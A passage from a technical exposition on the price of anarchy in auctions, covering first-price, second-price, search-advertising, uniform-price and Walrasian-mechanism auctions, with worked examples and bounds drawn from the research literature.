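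With many items, however, no-regret learning is hard. The number of possible lists of bids grows exponentially with the number of items. Roughgarden and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Daskalakis and Syrgkanis that, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no fast algorithm guarantees no regret in these auctions in the worst case. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis also propose a weaker standard, no-envy learning, which fast algorithms can meet and which preserves most of the welfare guarantees.

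Private valuations cause another problem, because a buyer who doesn't know the others' valuations can't work out the best allocation and so doesn't know which items to aim for. To get around this, the buyer draws a valuation for each rival from the known distributions, works out the best allocation for this imaginary market, and bids for the set they would get in it. Roughgarden calls the imaginary rivals doppelgangers.

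This works if valuations are independent. The imaginary rivals then have the same distribution of valuations as the real ones, so the sets the buyer aims for are worth as much on average as those it would get in the real best allocation. The real rivals' bids are also independent of the buyer's own valuation. The smoothness inequality therefore applies to a list of valuations and an independently drawn list of bids, so expected welfare in every Bayes-Nash equilibrium is at least 63% of the expected optimum.

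With correlated valuations, the loss can grow without limit as the number of buyers n increases. In one family of examples in *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient*, the ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare grows at least in proportion to n^(1/6). The loss stays bounded with a single item because the alternative bid that the proof considers for each buyer depends only on that buyer's own value, not on imagined values for rivals.

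### Subadditive valuations

Composition relies on splitting a set's value into shares, which isn't always possible for subadditive valuations. With m items, the shares may cover only a fraction of the value on the order of 1/log m. The smoothness argument then gives a bound on the price of anarchy that grows with log m.

In *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient*, Feldman, Fu, Gravin and Lucier construct the buyer's alternative bid without using shares. Let S be the buyer's set in the best allocation, and let p be the list of the highest rival bids on the items in S. In a mixed equilibrium, p is random. The alternative bid is another list q, drawn independently from the same distribution as p.

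Each item in S then falls into one of two groups: the items W that the buyer wins because q is higher, and the items L that the buyer loses because p is higher. Together they make up S, so by subadditivity

v(W) + v(L) ≥ v(S).

Since p and q have the same distribution, swapping them changes nothing on average, so W and L have the same expected value. The buyer therefore wins items worth at least v(S)/2 on average. The payment is at most the total of q, whose average is the same as that of p. Ties don't matter, because the buyer can bid very slightly more than q. Hence

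expected utility ≥ v(S)/2 − expected total price of S.

The rest of the proof is the same as for the half-value bid, so the price of anarchy is at most 2, meaning that every equilibrium achieves at least 50% of the optimal welfare in expectation. The best earlier bound, by Hassidim and colleagues, grew with the logarithm of the number of buyers.

This isn't strictly a smoothness argument, because the alternative bid differs for each equilibrium. But that bid depends only on the distribution of the rivals' bids, not on the bids they actually make, so the bound also covers coarse correlated equilibria. The bound also extends to independent private valuations if we use imaginary rivals.

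### Markets that reach the bounds

Christodoulou and colleagues prove that neither bound can be improved, even for mixed equilibria with known valuations. Their example for the 63% bound avoids a problem in the opening example, where a buyer who could bid on everything would always find a free item.

The smallest version has four items in a two-by-two grid. Carol gets a value of 1 from her first item in each column and nothing from a second. Dan values items the same way, but by row. The best allocation gives Carol one diagonal and Dan the other, for a welfare of 4.

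In the mixed equilibrium, Carol picks a row at random and bids the same random amount on both its items. Dan does the same with a column. The amounts have the same distribution as in the opening example. The row and the column share one item, which goes to the higher bidder. Neither bids seriously on the fourth item, so it goes to a dummy buyer who has no use for it, and welfare is always 3.

In each column, Dan bids the same amount on both items or nothing on either. If Carol loses one of them, the other isn't free, and she would lose it too with a lower bid, so a second bid in the same column can't help her.

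The general version has n buyers and nⁿ items, and its equilibrium achieves 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ of the optimum. This share is 70% with three buyers and 27 items, 65% with ten buyers and ten billion items, and approaches 63% as n grows. All the valuations are submodular, so the 1.58 bound is exact for submodular as well as XOS valuations. The market would clear with every item priced at zero, since the best allocation gives each buyer all they could want. As in the opening example, the loss comes entirely from buyers failing to coordinate.

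For subadditive valuations, the example uses the same bids as the AND-OR game with m items. The OR buyer still wants any single item, worth v. The other buyer now gets 1 from having some but not all of the items and 2 from having all m, where the AND buyer got 0 and 1. This valuation is subadditive, but the last item adds as much value as the other m − 1 together. To try to win it, the buyer has to raise its bids on every item, because it can't tell which one the rival will go for.

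With v = 1/√m, this buyer bids 0 on every item with probability 1 − 1/√m, and then gets all but one of the items for free. The optimal welfare is 2, but expected welfare in equilibrium is at most 1 + 2/√m − 1/m. The price of anarchy is therefore at least 1.68 with 100 items, where the equilibrium achieves at most about 60% of the optimum, and at least 1.96 with 10,000 items, where it achieves at most about 51%.

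No simple auction can give a better guarantee for subadditive valuations, and none can beat 63% for XOS valuations. Both limits follow from the same kind of communication argument as for complements. For submodular valuations, that argument only rules out guarantees above about 82%. In 2016, Roughgarden and colleagues listed as an open question whether some other simple auction could beat 63% for submodular valuations.

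### The bidders' part and the auction's part

Hartline, Hoy and Taggart (2023), in *Robust Analysis of Auction Equilibria*, split the loss into a part due to how well bidders can respond to prices and a part due to the auction's rules. Both parts depend on each buyer's threshold, the lowest bid that would win given everyone else's bids.

The bidders' part, called individual efficiency, is the largest η for which a buyer's best expected utility plus the average threshold is always at least η times the buyer's value. In a pure equilibrium, the threshold is a fixed amount t. If t is below the buyer's value v, a bid just above t earns almost v − t, and adding t gives v. Otherwise, the sum is at least t, which is at least v. So η is 1.

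A random threshold makes this harder, because the buyer has to choose one bid before knowing it. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be 0 or v/2. A tiny bid wins half the time and a bid just above v/2 always wins, but each earns about v/2 on average. The average threshold is v/4, so the buyer's average earnings plus the average threshold come to 0.75v. A buyer who knew the threshold in advance would earn 0.75v on average, and the sum would be v. By the same calculation as before, the smallest possible sum over all distributions of the threshold is (1 − 1/e)v. In an all-pay auction it is v/2.

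The auction's part is its competitive efficiency, μ. This is the worst ratio, over all lists of bids, of the revenue to the most the seller could collect by choosing the winners and charging each their threshold. In a first-price auction for one item, every loser's threshold is the highest bid, which is also the revenue, so μ is 1.

Equilibrium welfare is at least η × μ times the optimum. For a first-price auction, this bound is 100% in pure equilibria and 63% when bids are random, so any loss comes from unpredictable prices. The same is true when the seller auctions many items separately to buyers who each want only one, if their bids are independent.

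An auction that accepts bids on bundles can have the opposite problem. Suppose the auction picks the combination of bids with the highest total. Two buyers each bid 1 for all m items together, while m other buyers each want a different single item, worth 1 to them, and bid 0. Each single-item buyer would have to bid more than 1 to win alone, so these buyers' thresholds add up to m, but the revenue is only 1. This is a pure equilibrium with a welfare of 1, although a welfare of m is possible. Every buyer knows exactly what they would have to pay, so η is 1 and the whole loss comes from the rules, with μ = 1/m. Hartline and colleagues note that a simpler, greedy rule for choosing winners raises μ to 1/√m.

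### Worst cases and ordinary auctions

A price of anarchy of 1.58 describes the worst equilibrium of the worst market, so it doesn't imply that buyers usually waste 37% of the value. The known examples that come close to it are very large and highly symmetric. A smoothness argument also gives the same bound for pure and coarse correlated equilibria, so it guarantees only 63% of the optimal value for pure equilibria, even though these are always efficient.

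Worst cases can also be misleading when comparing auctions. With subadditive valuations, separate first-price auctions and separate all-pay auctions have the same price of anarchy, 2. But suppose Alice values a single item at 1 and Bob values it at 2. A mixed equilibrium of a first-price auction loses no welfare. In an all-pay auction, Bob bids an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Alice bids 0 half the time and otherwise draws her bid the same way. She wins a quarter of the time, so expected welfare is 1.75 instead of 2. By contrast, if all values come independently from the same distribution, the two auctions are equally efficient, although smoothness guarantees 63% of the optimal welfare for a single first-price auction and 50% for a single all-pay auction.

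Data on actual bids can give a sharper estimate. The worst case for bidders requires thresholds to follow a particular, widely spread distribution, and bid records can be used to measure how much they actually vary. Suppose a buyer's threshold is always between 40% and 50% of their value, with every amount in that range equally likely. Bidding 50% always wins and earns half the value, and the average threshold is 45%, so the bidders' part is 0.95 instead of 0.63. If this held for every buyer, a first-price auction would achieve at least 95% of the optimum. Hartline and colleagues cite 2015 work by Hoy and others that derives welfare bounds from data in this way, without inferring what the items are worth to the bidders.

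## Second-price and search-advertising auctions

In a second-price auction for one item, the highest bidder wins and pays the highest losing bid. Your bid therefore decides whether you win but not what you pay. If the highest rival bid is below your value, bidding your value wins the item at a profit. If it is above your value, you could win only at a loss, which bidding your value avoids. Bidding your value is therefore weakly dominant, meaning that no other bid ever does better, and if everyone does it, the item goes to the person who values it most.

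But the auction has other equilibria. Suppose, as before, that Alice, a buyer with value 1, bids 10 and Bob, a buyer with value 2, bids 0. Bob would have to pay 10 to win, so neither can gain by changing their bid, and welfare is 1 instead of the optimal 2. If Bob's value were 9, optimal welfare would be nine times equilibrium welfare, and the ratio grows without limit as Bob's value rises, provided Alice bids more than that value. The price of anarchy is therefore unbounded even for pure equilibria with known values, although the price of stability is 1.

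To get any guarantee, researchers assume no overbidding, which in the simplest case means that nobody bids more than the item is worth to them. With one item, this assumption restores efficiency. Alice then bids at most 1, so Bob can always win at a price of at most 1, and he would give up a gain of at least 1 by letting her win.

### Many items

With several items in separate second-price auctions, pure equilibria can be inefficient even without overbidding. Suppose two buyers each want only one item and make these bids:

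| | Value of A | Value of B | Bid on A | Bid on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Buyer 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Buyer 1 wins B and buyer 2 wins A, and each pays nothing. Welfare is 2, but it would be 4 if they swapped. To win A, buyer 1 would have to outbid buyer 2 and pay 1. That would give buyer 1 a utility of 2 − 1 = 1, the same as B already gives, and keeping B as well would add nothing. Buyer 2 is in the same position, so this is a pure equilibrium.

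A first-price auction rules this out because each item has a single price, the highest bid, which the winner pays and a challenger has to beat. Here the winner of A pays 0 but a challenger would pay 1. Adding up the two buyers' reasons for not switching gives

2 − 0 ≥ 4 − 2.

The left side is equilibrium welfare minus what the winners pay, and the right side is optimal welfare minus what the challengers would pay. In the first welfare theorem, the two payments are equal and cancel. Here they differ by 2, which equals the welfare lost.

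The same sum gives a general bound. Any buyer can win their set in the best allocation by outbidding the current winners, and would pay at most those winners' bids. So, for pure equilibria,

welfare − revenue ≥ optimal welfare − total of the winning bids.

If each buyer's winning bids add up to no more than the value of what they win, the winning bids total at most the equilibrium welfare. Equilibrium welfare is therefore at least half the optimum, so the price of anarchy is at most 2. The example shows that this bound can't be improved.

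According to *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient*, Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira proved the bound of 2 for XOS valuations in 2008, including for private values. Later work extended it to all valuations, but only for pure equilibria. Pure equilibria match what economists call conditional equilibria, in which buyers don't want to add items to their sets at the going prices but may want to swap items. If both items in the example cost 1 and buyer 1 holds B, buyer 1 has no reason to add A but would exchange B for A.

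Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026), in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, prove that the bound of 2 also holds for mixed and coarse correlated equilibria, for any valuations. Unlike in a first-price auction, buyers who need a whole bundle can bid very high without raising the price they pay. If a buyer wants k items and bids 100k times the average highest rival bid on each, then by Markov's inequality they lose any one item with probability at most 1/(100k), and so win the whole bundle at least 99% of the time. Their average payment is no more than the sum of the average highest rival bids. So a constant guarantee is possible despite the exposure problem, provided that buyers' winning bids don't, on average, exceed the value of what they win.

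*Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* gives a weaker guarantee when valuations are private. If they are also independent and subadditive, the price of anarchy is at most 4 (25%) in second-price auctions, compared with 2 in first-price auctions. Bhawalkar and Roughgarden showed in 2011 that the second-price figure is more than 2, and that with correlated valuations it can grow at least in proportion to n^(1/4), where n is the number of buyers.

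### Is no-overbidding a reasonable assumption?

The main argument for assuming that bidders don't overbid is that overbidding on a single item brings risk without benefit. Alice does as well with a bid of 1 as with a bid of 10 unless someone else bids between the two, in which case the higher bid wins her the item at a loss. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2012), in *Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions*, conclude that bidders will avoid such bids and regard the equilibria that depend on them as artificial.

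However, Alice has no reason to lower her bid as long as Bob bids 0. If they repeat the auction, she gets the item for free every time, and Bob sees that winning would have cost him 10. Neither has any regret, so they may never learn to leave this equilibrium. Alice's high bid also helps her because it discourages Bob from bidding more.

Ruling out bids that are too high while allowing bids that are too low is also somewhat arbitrary. In the example with two items, buyer 1 bids 0 on A. A bid of 1 would never be worse and would sometimes be better, because A adds at least 1 to whatever else buyer 1 wins. If buyer 1 bid 1 on A, buyer 2 would have to pay 1 for it and would rather outbid buyer 1 on B. The inefficient equilibrium, like Alice's, therefore depends on a weakly dominated bid.

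With many items, it matters a lot how the assumption is stated. The strong version requires that a buyer's bids on any set of items add up to no more than the value of that set. This excludes some sensible bids. Suppose you want only one of two items and value either at 2. You expect the highest rival bid to be 1.50 on one and 5 on the other, but you don't know which is which. If you bid 1.60 on both, you always win exactly one and gain 0.50. The strong version forbids this because your bids add up to 3.20, more than the 2 that the pair is worth to you. The weak version allows it, because it requires only that your winning bids add up, on average, to no more than the average value of what you win.

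The assumption can also limit the alternative bids that buyers may consider. Suppose there are 100 items, a large buyer who values all 100 together at 1 and anything less at 0, and a rival who values any single item at 0.10. The rival picks an item at random and bids 0.10 on it. The large buyer could bid 0.11 on every item and win all 100 for just 0.10, but those bids add up to 11, so they are ruled out if the weak version applies to alternative bids too. Bidding more than 0.10 on only k of the items is also ruled out, because the large buyer would win all 100 only k% of the time, for an average value of k/100, while its winning bids would total at least k/10. So the large buyer stays out, and welfare is 0.10 instead of 1.

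This explains why *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* reports losses that grow with the square root of the number of items under weak no-overbidding, while Kroll and colleagues prove a bound of 2. Kroll and colleagues apply the condition only to equilibrium bids and let buyers consider any alternative. They argue that if the condition also restricted the alternatives, a set of bids could count as an equilibrium only because the profitable reply was ruled out. Their version seems more reasonable, because a buyer who can win a lot worth 1 for 0.10 is unlikely to be put off by the size of the bids needed.

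### Auctions for advertising slots

Search engines sell several advertising slots next to the results of a search, and slots nearer the top get more clicks. In the generalised second-price auction, each advertiser submits one bid, stated as a price per click. The highest bidder gets the top slot, the next highest gets the second, and so on. For each click, an advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser ranked just below. Edelman et al. and Varian set out the standard model in 2007, and Caragiannis et al. described the auction in 2012 as by far the most popular method for selling search ads.

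With a single slot, the generalized second-price auction is an ordinary second-price auction. With more slots, bidding your value is no longer a dominant strategy. Suppose the top slot gets 100 clicks and the second gets 50, and Bob values a click at 2. If his only rival bids 1.50, bidding his value of 2 wins him the top slot for a profit of 100 × 0.50 = 50. Bidding 1 gets him the second slot for free, for a profit of 50 × 2 = 100.

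If the rival is Alice, who values a click at 1, the auction has both efficient and inefficient equilibria:

| Alice's bid | Bob's bid | Top slot | Alice's profit | Bob's profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | Bob, at 0.50 per click | 50 | 150 | 250 |
| 1 | 0 | Alice, for free | 100 | 100 | 200 |

In the inefficient equilibrium, Bob would have to pay 1 per click to get the top slot, which would give him a profit of 100 × 1 = 100, the same as he gets now. Neither bidder bids more than a click is worth to them. Optimal welfare is 250, which is 1.25 times the welfare in this equilibrium.

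Bob envies Alice in this equilibrium, because he would make 200 from her slot at the price she pays. But he can't get that price, because he would have to pay her bid. Edelman et al. and Varian therefore focus on equilibria in which no advertiser would rather have the slot just above at the price its occupant pays. These "locally envy-free" equilibria always exist when values are known, and they are always efficient. The price of each slot is the same for everybody, and everyone prefers their own slot at those prices, so the slots and prices form a Walrasian equilibrium.

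In the example, the equilibrium is envy-free if Alice bids between 0.50 and 1 and Bob bids more than Alice. If the price were below 0.50, Alice would prefer Bob's slot, and if it were above 1, Bob would prefer hers. At 0.50, Bob pays 50 in total, which equals what Alice loses by getting 50 fewer clicks. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, an auction in which truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, charges each bidder the loss they cause others. The generalised second-price auction always has an equilibrium with the same payments.

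An efficient equilibrium always exists, so the price of stability is 1. But Caragiannis and colleagues point out that there were only informal arguments for expecting advertisers to settle on an envy-free equilibrium, so they study all equilibria in which no advertiser overbids.

### How much the slots auction can lose

With two advertisers and two slots, the worst pure equilibrium is easy to find. Scale the numbers so that Bob's value and the top slot's clicks are both 1. Let x be Alice's value and a the number of clicks in the second slot, both at most 1. If Alice has the top slot, Bob makes at most a. He could take her slot for at most x per click and make at least 1 − x, so equilibrium requires a ≥ 1 − x. The ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare is

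(1 + ax)/(a + x),

which falls as a rises, so the worst case is a = 1 − x. The ratio is then 1 + x − x², which is highest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1.25. Bob stays in the lower slot only if the two slots are similar enough or Alice's value is high enough, and in either case the mistake costs little.

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that with three advertisers and three slots, the price of anarchy is 1.259, so every equilibrium achieves at least 79% of the optimal welfare. With any number of advertisers and slots, the price of anarchy is at most 1.282, which guarantees at least 78%. Both results are for pure equilibria where advertisers know each other's values.

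A version of the smoothness argument applies to random bids. Suppose an advertiser with value v, who would get slot s in the best allocation, bids v/2.

- If this wins slot s or a better one, the advertiser makes at least v/2 per click on at least as many clicks as slot s gets.
- Otherwise, the current occupant of slot s must be bidding at least v/2, and so, without overbidding, must value a click at v/2 or more.

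Either way, the advertiser's profit is at least half of what slot s is worth to them, minus what it is worth to its current occupant. Adding up over all the advertisers gives

total profit ≥ half of optimal welfare − equilibrium welfare.

Total profit is at most equilibrium welfare, so the price of anarchy is at most 4, meaning equilibrium welfare is at least 25% of the optimum. The same bid gives a bound of 2 in a first-price auction, where the amount subtracted is the seller's revenue. Here the amount subtracted is the occupants' value, because the occupants don't pay what they bid.

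Using a random deviating bid instead of v/2 in the proof lowers the bound to 3.16 (32%). Caragiannis and colleagues improve it further with two observations. An advertiser who should have the top slot can safely bid their full value, because there is no higher slot they could win by mistake at too high a price. Every bid except the highest sets the price of the slot above, so revenue covers some of the bids. For known values, this gives a price of anarchy of at most 2.310 (43%) for mixed and coarse correlated equilibria, and therefore also for no-regret learning.

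Kroll and colleagues show that 2.310 is exact for coarse correlated equilibria. It equals 1/(1 − w), where w ≈ 0.567 solves w·eʷ = 1. ChatGPT produced the first version of their worst-case example after long discussion, and they checked and rewrote it. In this example, the no-overbidding condition holds only on average. If advertisers never bid more than a click is worth to them, the worst known example is still the pure equilibrium with a ratio of 1.259, so the worst-case ratio is between 1.259 and 2.310.

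Real auctions are less predictable, because the ranking also depends on how likely people are to click on each ad. The search engine multiplies each bid by a quality factor and ranks advertisers by the result. If an ad with quality 0.10 and a bid of 1 competes with an ad with quality 0.05 and a bid of 1.60, the products are 0.10 and 0.08. The first ad wins and pays 0.08/0.10 = 0.80 per click, the lowest bid that would have kept its place. Quality factors depend on things like the user's location and search history, so advertisers can't know them in advance.

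Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is still at most 2.927 (at least 34% of the optimal welfare) when values and quality factors are both uncertain, however they are correlated and even if some advertisers know more than others. The guarantee covers correlated values because each alternative bid in the proof depends only on the advertiser's own value. But an efficient equilibrium may no longer exist, even if all values are drawn independently from the same distribution. A first-price auction for one item is efficient in that case.

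Ignoring quality would be much worse. Yahoo! used to rank ads by bid alone, and the loss from doing this can grow in proportion to the range of quality factors. If one ad is ten times as likely as another to be clicked but is worth slightly less per click, ranking by bid gives a single slot to the wrong ad and can lose almost 90% of the slot's value.

### Estimates from real bids

Hoy, Nekipelov and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Efficiency Guarantees from Data*, look for the largest efficiency loss consistent with a set of observed bids, assuming that the bids come from an equilibrium.

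They studied 11 search phrases on Bing Ads, Microsoft's search advertising system, using one week of auctions for each. For each advertiser, they simulated the week's auctions at every possible bid in whole cents, to see how many clicks each bid would have won and at what price. This gives an average threshold, which measures how expensive clicks were for that advertiser. They then assigned advertisers to slots so as to make the total of these thresholds, weighted by clicks, as large as possible, and divided that total by the actual revenue. If this ratio is r, equilibrium welfare is at least

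(1 − e⁻ʳ)/r

of the optimum. If r = 1, this is the familiar 63%. A smaller r gives a better guarantee, because an advertiser who is missing out on valuable clicks could then have bought them cheaply, and in equilibrium would have done so.

For nine of the phrases, r was between 0.38 and 0.51, which guarantees 78% to 83% of the optimum. For the other two, r was 1.56 and 2.97, and the guarantees were only 51% and 32%. The average guarantee across all eleven phrases is 73%. The average of about 80% that Hoy and colleagues report fits only the nine better phrases. Even the lowest of these guarantees improves on theory alone, which guarantees nothing for these auctions because Bing's ranking scores differed from the ads' click probabilities. If the two had matched, the worst-case guarantee would have been about 34%.

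These percentages are lower limits on efficiency, so the actual loss may have been much smaller. But they hold only if advertisers had independent values and bid optimally given what they knew. Hoy and colleagues also used each advertiser's average quality score, although the scores varied between auctions.

The usual alternative is to infer each advertiser's value from their bid and then compute welfare directly. This requires a one-to-one relationship between bids and values, which complex auctions often lack. It also needs more data. Even in a first-price auction for one item, cutting the error in the inferred values to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many auctions, while cutting the error in r to a tenth takes roughly 100 times as many.

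In *Equilibria in Auctions with Ad Types*, Elzayn, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues (2021) studied auctions that sell slots to different types of ad, including under generalised second-price rules. They ran simulations using bidding data from a large advertising platform and bidders that use no-regret learning. The ratio of optimal to realised welfare was generally lower than the worst-case bounds they had proved for these auctions.

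## Uniform-price auctions and reported demand

A seller with many identical units, such as government bonds or emission permits, can ask buyers how much they would buy at each price, then sell all the units at one price where reported demand equals supply. This resembles the market in the first welfare theorem, except that buyers choose what demand to report. In a uniform-price auction, each buyer submits a bid for each unit they want. The k highest bids win the k units, and winners pay the highest losing bid for each unit they win. With one unit, this is a second-price auction.

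### Asking for less

In the earlier example, a large buyer values each of two identical units at 10, and a small buyer wants only one and values it at 6. If both bid honestly, the bids are 10, 10 and 6, so the large buyer wins both units at a price of 6 each and gains 8. If the large buyer bids for only one unit, the bids of 10 and 6 both win. No bid loses, so the price is 0 and the large buyer gains 10.

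Economists call this demand reduction. The second unit is worth 10 to the large buyer, but winning it would raise the price of both units from 0 to 6, so the buyer would pay 12 more. The small buyer gets a unit for free and can't do better either. This is therefore a pure equilibrium, with a welfare of 16, or 80% of the optimal 20 (a ratio of 1.25).

The trick works because the small buyer's bid of 6 makes the second unit expensive for the large buyer but costs the small buyer nothing. If winners paid their own bid for each unit, the small buyer would lower this bid to almost nothing, and the large buyer could then buy the second unit cheaply without paying more for the first.

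The uniform-price auction also has an efficient equilibrium here. If the large buyer bids 6 on both units and the small buyer bids 0, the large buyer gets both for free, and the small buyer would have to pay 6 to win one. But a buyer who wants a single unit can never do better than bidding its value, so the small buyer's bid of 0 is weakly dominated. If the small buyer bids 6, the large buyer's best reply is to ask for one unit. Ruling out dominated bids therefore removes the efficient equilibrium, whereas in a second-price auction for one item it removes the inefficient ones.

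### How much the uniform-price auction can lose

With more small buyers, a large buyer may give up a larger share of the units. Suppose there are ten units, each worth 1 to the large buyer. Six small buyers want one unit each, value it at 1/5, 1/3, 3/7, 1/2, 5/9 and 3/5, and bid their true values. If the large buyer asks for four units, everyone gets what they asked for, the price is 0 and the large buyer gains 4. To get a fifth unit, the large buyer must outbid the lowest small buyer and pay 1/5 for each of the five, for a gain of 5 × 4/5 = 4. Getting all ten means paying 3/5 for each, which also gives a gain of 4. No other quantity does better, so asking for four is an equilibrium. Welfare is 6.62, and the optimum is 10.

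As markets of this kind get larger, the large buyer asks for about 37% of the units and welfare falls towards 63% of the optimum. *On the Inefficiency of the Uniform Price Auction* (2012) proves that welfare is never below this limit in a pure equilibrium without weakly dominated bids, provided that no buyer values an extra unit more than the one before.

The loss can be larger if small buyers also bid for units they have no use for. In an example by Kroll and colleagues, scaled here to 119 units, the large buyer values each of up to 109 units at 1. Ten small buyers want one unit each, and buyer i values it at 10bᵢ, where

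bᵢ = 10i/(19 + 10i).

Buyer i bids bᵢ on each of ten units. These bids add up to exactly what buyer i's units are worth, so they satisfy the no-overbidding assumption from the previous section. The large buyer asks for 19 units and gets them for free. Outbidding the first j small buyers would bring 19 + 10j units at a price of bⱼ each, for a gain of

(19 + 10j)(1 − bⱼ) = 19,

which is no improvement. The small buyers therefore keep 100 units, 90 of which are worthless to them. Welfare is about 88, compared with an optimum of 178.

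As the example grows, the ratio rises to 2.188, which means the equilibrium achieves about 46% of the optimal welfare. Kroll and colleagues prove that this limit is the exact price of anarchy when buyers don't overbid and each names one price and a quantity. The result holds for both pure and coarse correlated equilibria. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra worked out the proof of the upper bound from the researchers' directions and an earlier starting point, and the researchers checked and rewrote it.

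In the proof, each buyer considers asking for a random number of units, whereas the proofs for first-price auctions use a random price. To win j units, a buyer only has to beat the j lowest of the k highest rival bids, and pays the highest of those j bids for each unit. Asking for fewer units therefore lowers the price per unit. The probabilities are chosen so that the buyer's possible gains and the rivals' bids balance, whatever the rivals do.

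If buyers can bid a different amount for each unit, the price of anarchy over pure equilibria is still 2.188. Kroll and colleagues credit this result to 2019 work by Birmpas and others. Less is known about random bids in this case, where the best upper bound is 3.146 (32%), from *On the Inefficiency of Standard Multi-Unit Auctions* (2013).

### Paying your own bids for identical units

In a discriminatory auction, the k highest bids also win, but winners pay what they bid. Pure equilibria are efficient for the same reason as in separate first-price auctions. Every winning bid equals the highest losing bid, so every buyer is a price-taker.

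The following table compares the price of anarchy of the two auctions when extra units are never worth more than earlier ones and buyers can bid a different amount for each unit. The figures for the uniform-price auction assume no overbidding.

| Equilibria | Uniform price | Pay your own bids |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | 2.188 (46%) | 1 (100%) |
| Pure, without dominated bids | 1.58 (63%) | 1 (100%) |
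| Mixed | 2.188 to 3.146 (46% to 32%) | 1.109 to 1.58 (90% to 63%) |
| Coarse correlated | 2.188 to 3.146 (46% to 32%) | 1.58 (63%) |

*Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* gives the example behind the lower figure of 1.109 for mixed equilibria. If valuations are only subadditive, the price of anarchy of the discriminatory auction is exactly 2 (50%), the same as for separate items, and two buyers are enough to reach it. The known upper bound for pure equilibria of the uniform-price auction with subadditive valuations is 4 (25%).

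The discriminatory auction, in which winners pay their own bids, does better in these worst cases but not in every market. With one unit and private values, honest bids in the uniform-price auction give the item to the buyer who values it most, while a first-price auction sometimes gives it to someone else.

### The Walrasian mechanism

The same idea works for items that differ. In 1972 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed treating a market as a game in which participants report their preferences, truthfully or not, and a fixed procedure finds a market equilibrium from the reports. Babaioff, Lucier and colleagues study this game for indivisible items in *On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism* (2013), and note that the New York Stock Exchange sets its opening prices in a similar way.

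In the Walrasian mechanism, each buyer reports a valuation for every set of items. The valuation must satisfy gross substitutes, so that the reported market always has a Walrasian equilibrium. The auctioneer uses the prices and allocation of such an equilibrium. When several price lists would clear the market, the lowest price for each item is the amount by which one more copy would raise the maximum total reported value, and the highest is the amount by which losing the item would lower it.

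With one item and reports of 1 and 2, the lowest price is 1, as in a second-price auction, and the highest is 2, as in a first-price auction. In the two-unit example, the lowest price under honest reports is 6, because a third unit would go to the small buyer, who values it at 6. If the large buyer asks for only one unit, nobody asks for a third, and the lowest price is 0.

Under the lowest prices, honest reporting is an equilibrium when all valuations are additive or when each buyer wants only one item, but not in general. Overstating a value can also pay, as an example by Babaioff and colleagues with three items shows:

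- Anna values item 1 at 4, and also has a use for one of items 2 and 3, either of which adds 2.
- Ben wants one of items 1 and 2 and values either at 2.
- Cara values item 3 at 1.

With honest reports, every item costs 1, and Anna gets items 1 and 3 and gains 4. If she claims that item 3 is worth 3 to her, she still gets both, but items 1 and 2 become free and she gains 5. (The paper gives 6, but she still pays 1 for item 3.) The prices fall because Anna no longer seems willing to swap item 3 for item 2. With honest reports, an extra copy of item 1 would be worth 1, because Ben could take it, Anna could take item 2 instead of item 3, and Cara could get item 3.

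Overbidding is therefore not always a dominated strategy here, so Babaioff and colleagues measure how much buyers overbid. If no buyer risks paying more than 1 + γ times the value of what they win, whatever the others report, the price of anarchy is at most 4 + 2γ. When nobody risks a loss, γ is 0 and every equilibrium has at least a quarter of the optimal welfare.

### Why a quarter is guaranteed

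The proof considers what a buyer would gain by reporting exactly half of their true value for every set. Let Sᵢ\* be buyer i's set in the best allocation, and let T be the set they would win with this report. The mechanism picks the allocation with the highest reported total, and it could have given buyer i the set Sᵢ\* instead. Hence

vᵢ(T)/2 ≥ vᵢ(Sᵢ\*)/2 − Dᵢ,

where Dᵢ is how much the other buyers' reported total would fall if they lost access to Sᵢ\*. Buyer i never pays more than they reported, so they would gain at least vᵢ(T)/2. In equilibrium they must already gain at least that much.

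The Dᵢ add up to no more than the total reported value in equilibrium. To see why, imagine removing the sets Sᵢ\* one after another until no items are left, which wipes out the whole reported total. With gross substitutes, removing a set from a smaller collection does at least as much damage as removing it from the full one, so the losses along the way are at least as large as the Dᵢ. Without overbidding, the reported total is at most equilibrium welfare, W. Adding up over all the buyers gives

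total gains ≥ half of optimal welfare − W.

The buyers' total gains are at most W, so W is at least a quarter of the optimum. The same inequality gave the bound of 4 for advertising slots.

A buyer needs to know only their own valuation to report half of it, so the guarantee also covers mixed and coarse correlated equilibria, no-regret learning, and private valuations, including correlated ones. Separate item auctions have no such guarantee when valuations are correlated.

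In Babaioff and colleagues' worst example, described in the previous section, two buyers each bid only on the item they like less, and the ratio is 2. The Walrasian mechanism includes identical units as a special case, so the uniform-price example with a ratio of 2.188 applies here too. Buyers can now report different values for identical units, but this wouldn't help the large buyer, because the rivals treat all units alike. The price of anarchy is therefore between 2.188 (46%) and 4 (25%).

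The price of stability is 1. Starting from a Walrasian equilibrium for the true valuations, suppose each buyer reports the equilibrium prices as their values for the items they receive and 0 for all others. No two buyers report a positive value for the same item, so the lowest market-clearing prices are 0 and everyone gets their set for free. Taking someone else's item would cost at least its equilibrium price, so no buyer gains by doing so.

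The guarantee of a quarter of the optimal welfare also holds for XOS valuations if buyers may report only gross substitutes valuations, though when valuations are private they must also be independent across buyers. Restricting the reports ensures that the reported market has a Walrasian equilibrium, which a market with XOS valuations may lack. If buyers may report any XOS valuation and the auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest reported value, the guarantee falls to a sixth. With Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, it rises to half for gross substitutes valuations.

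### Small markets and large ones

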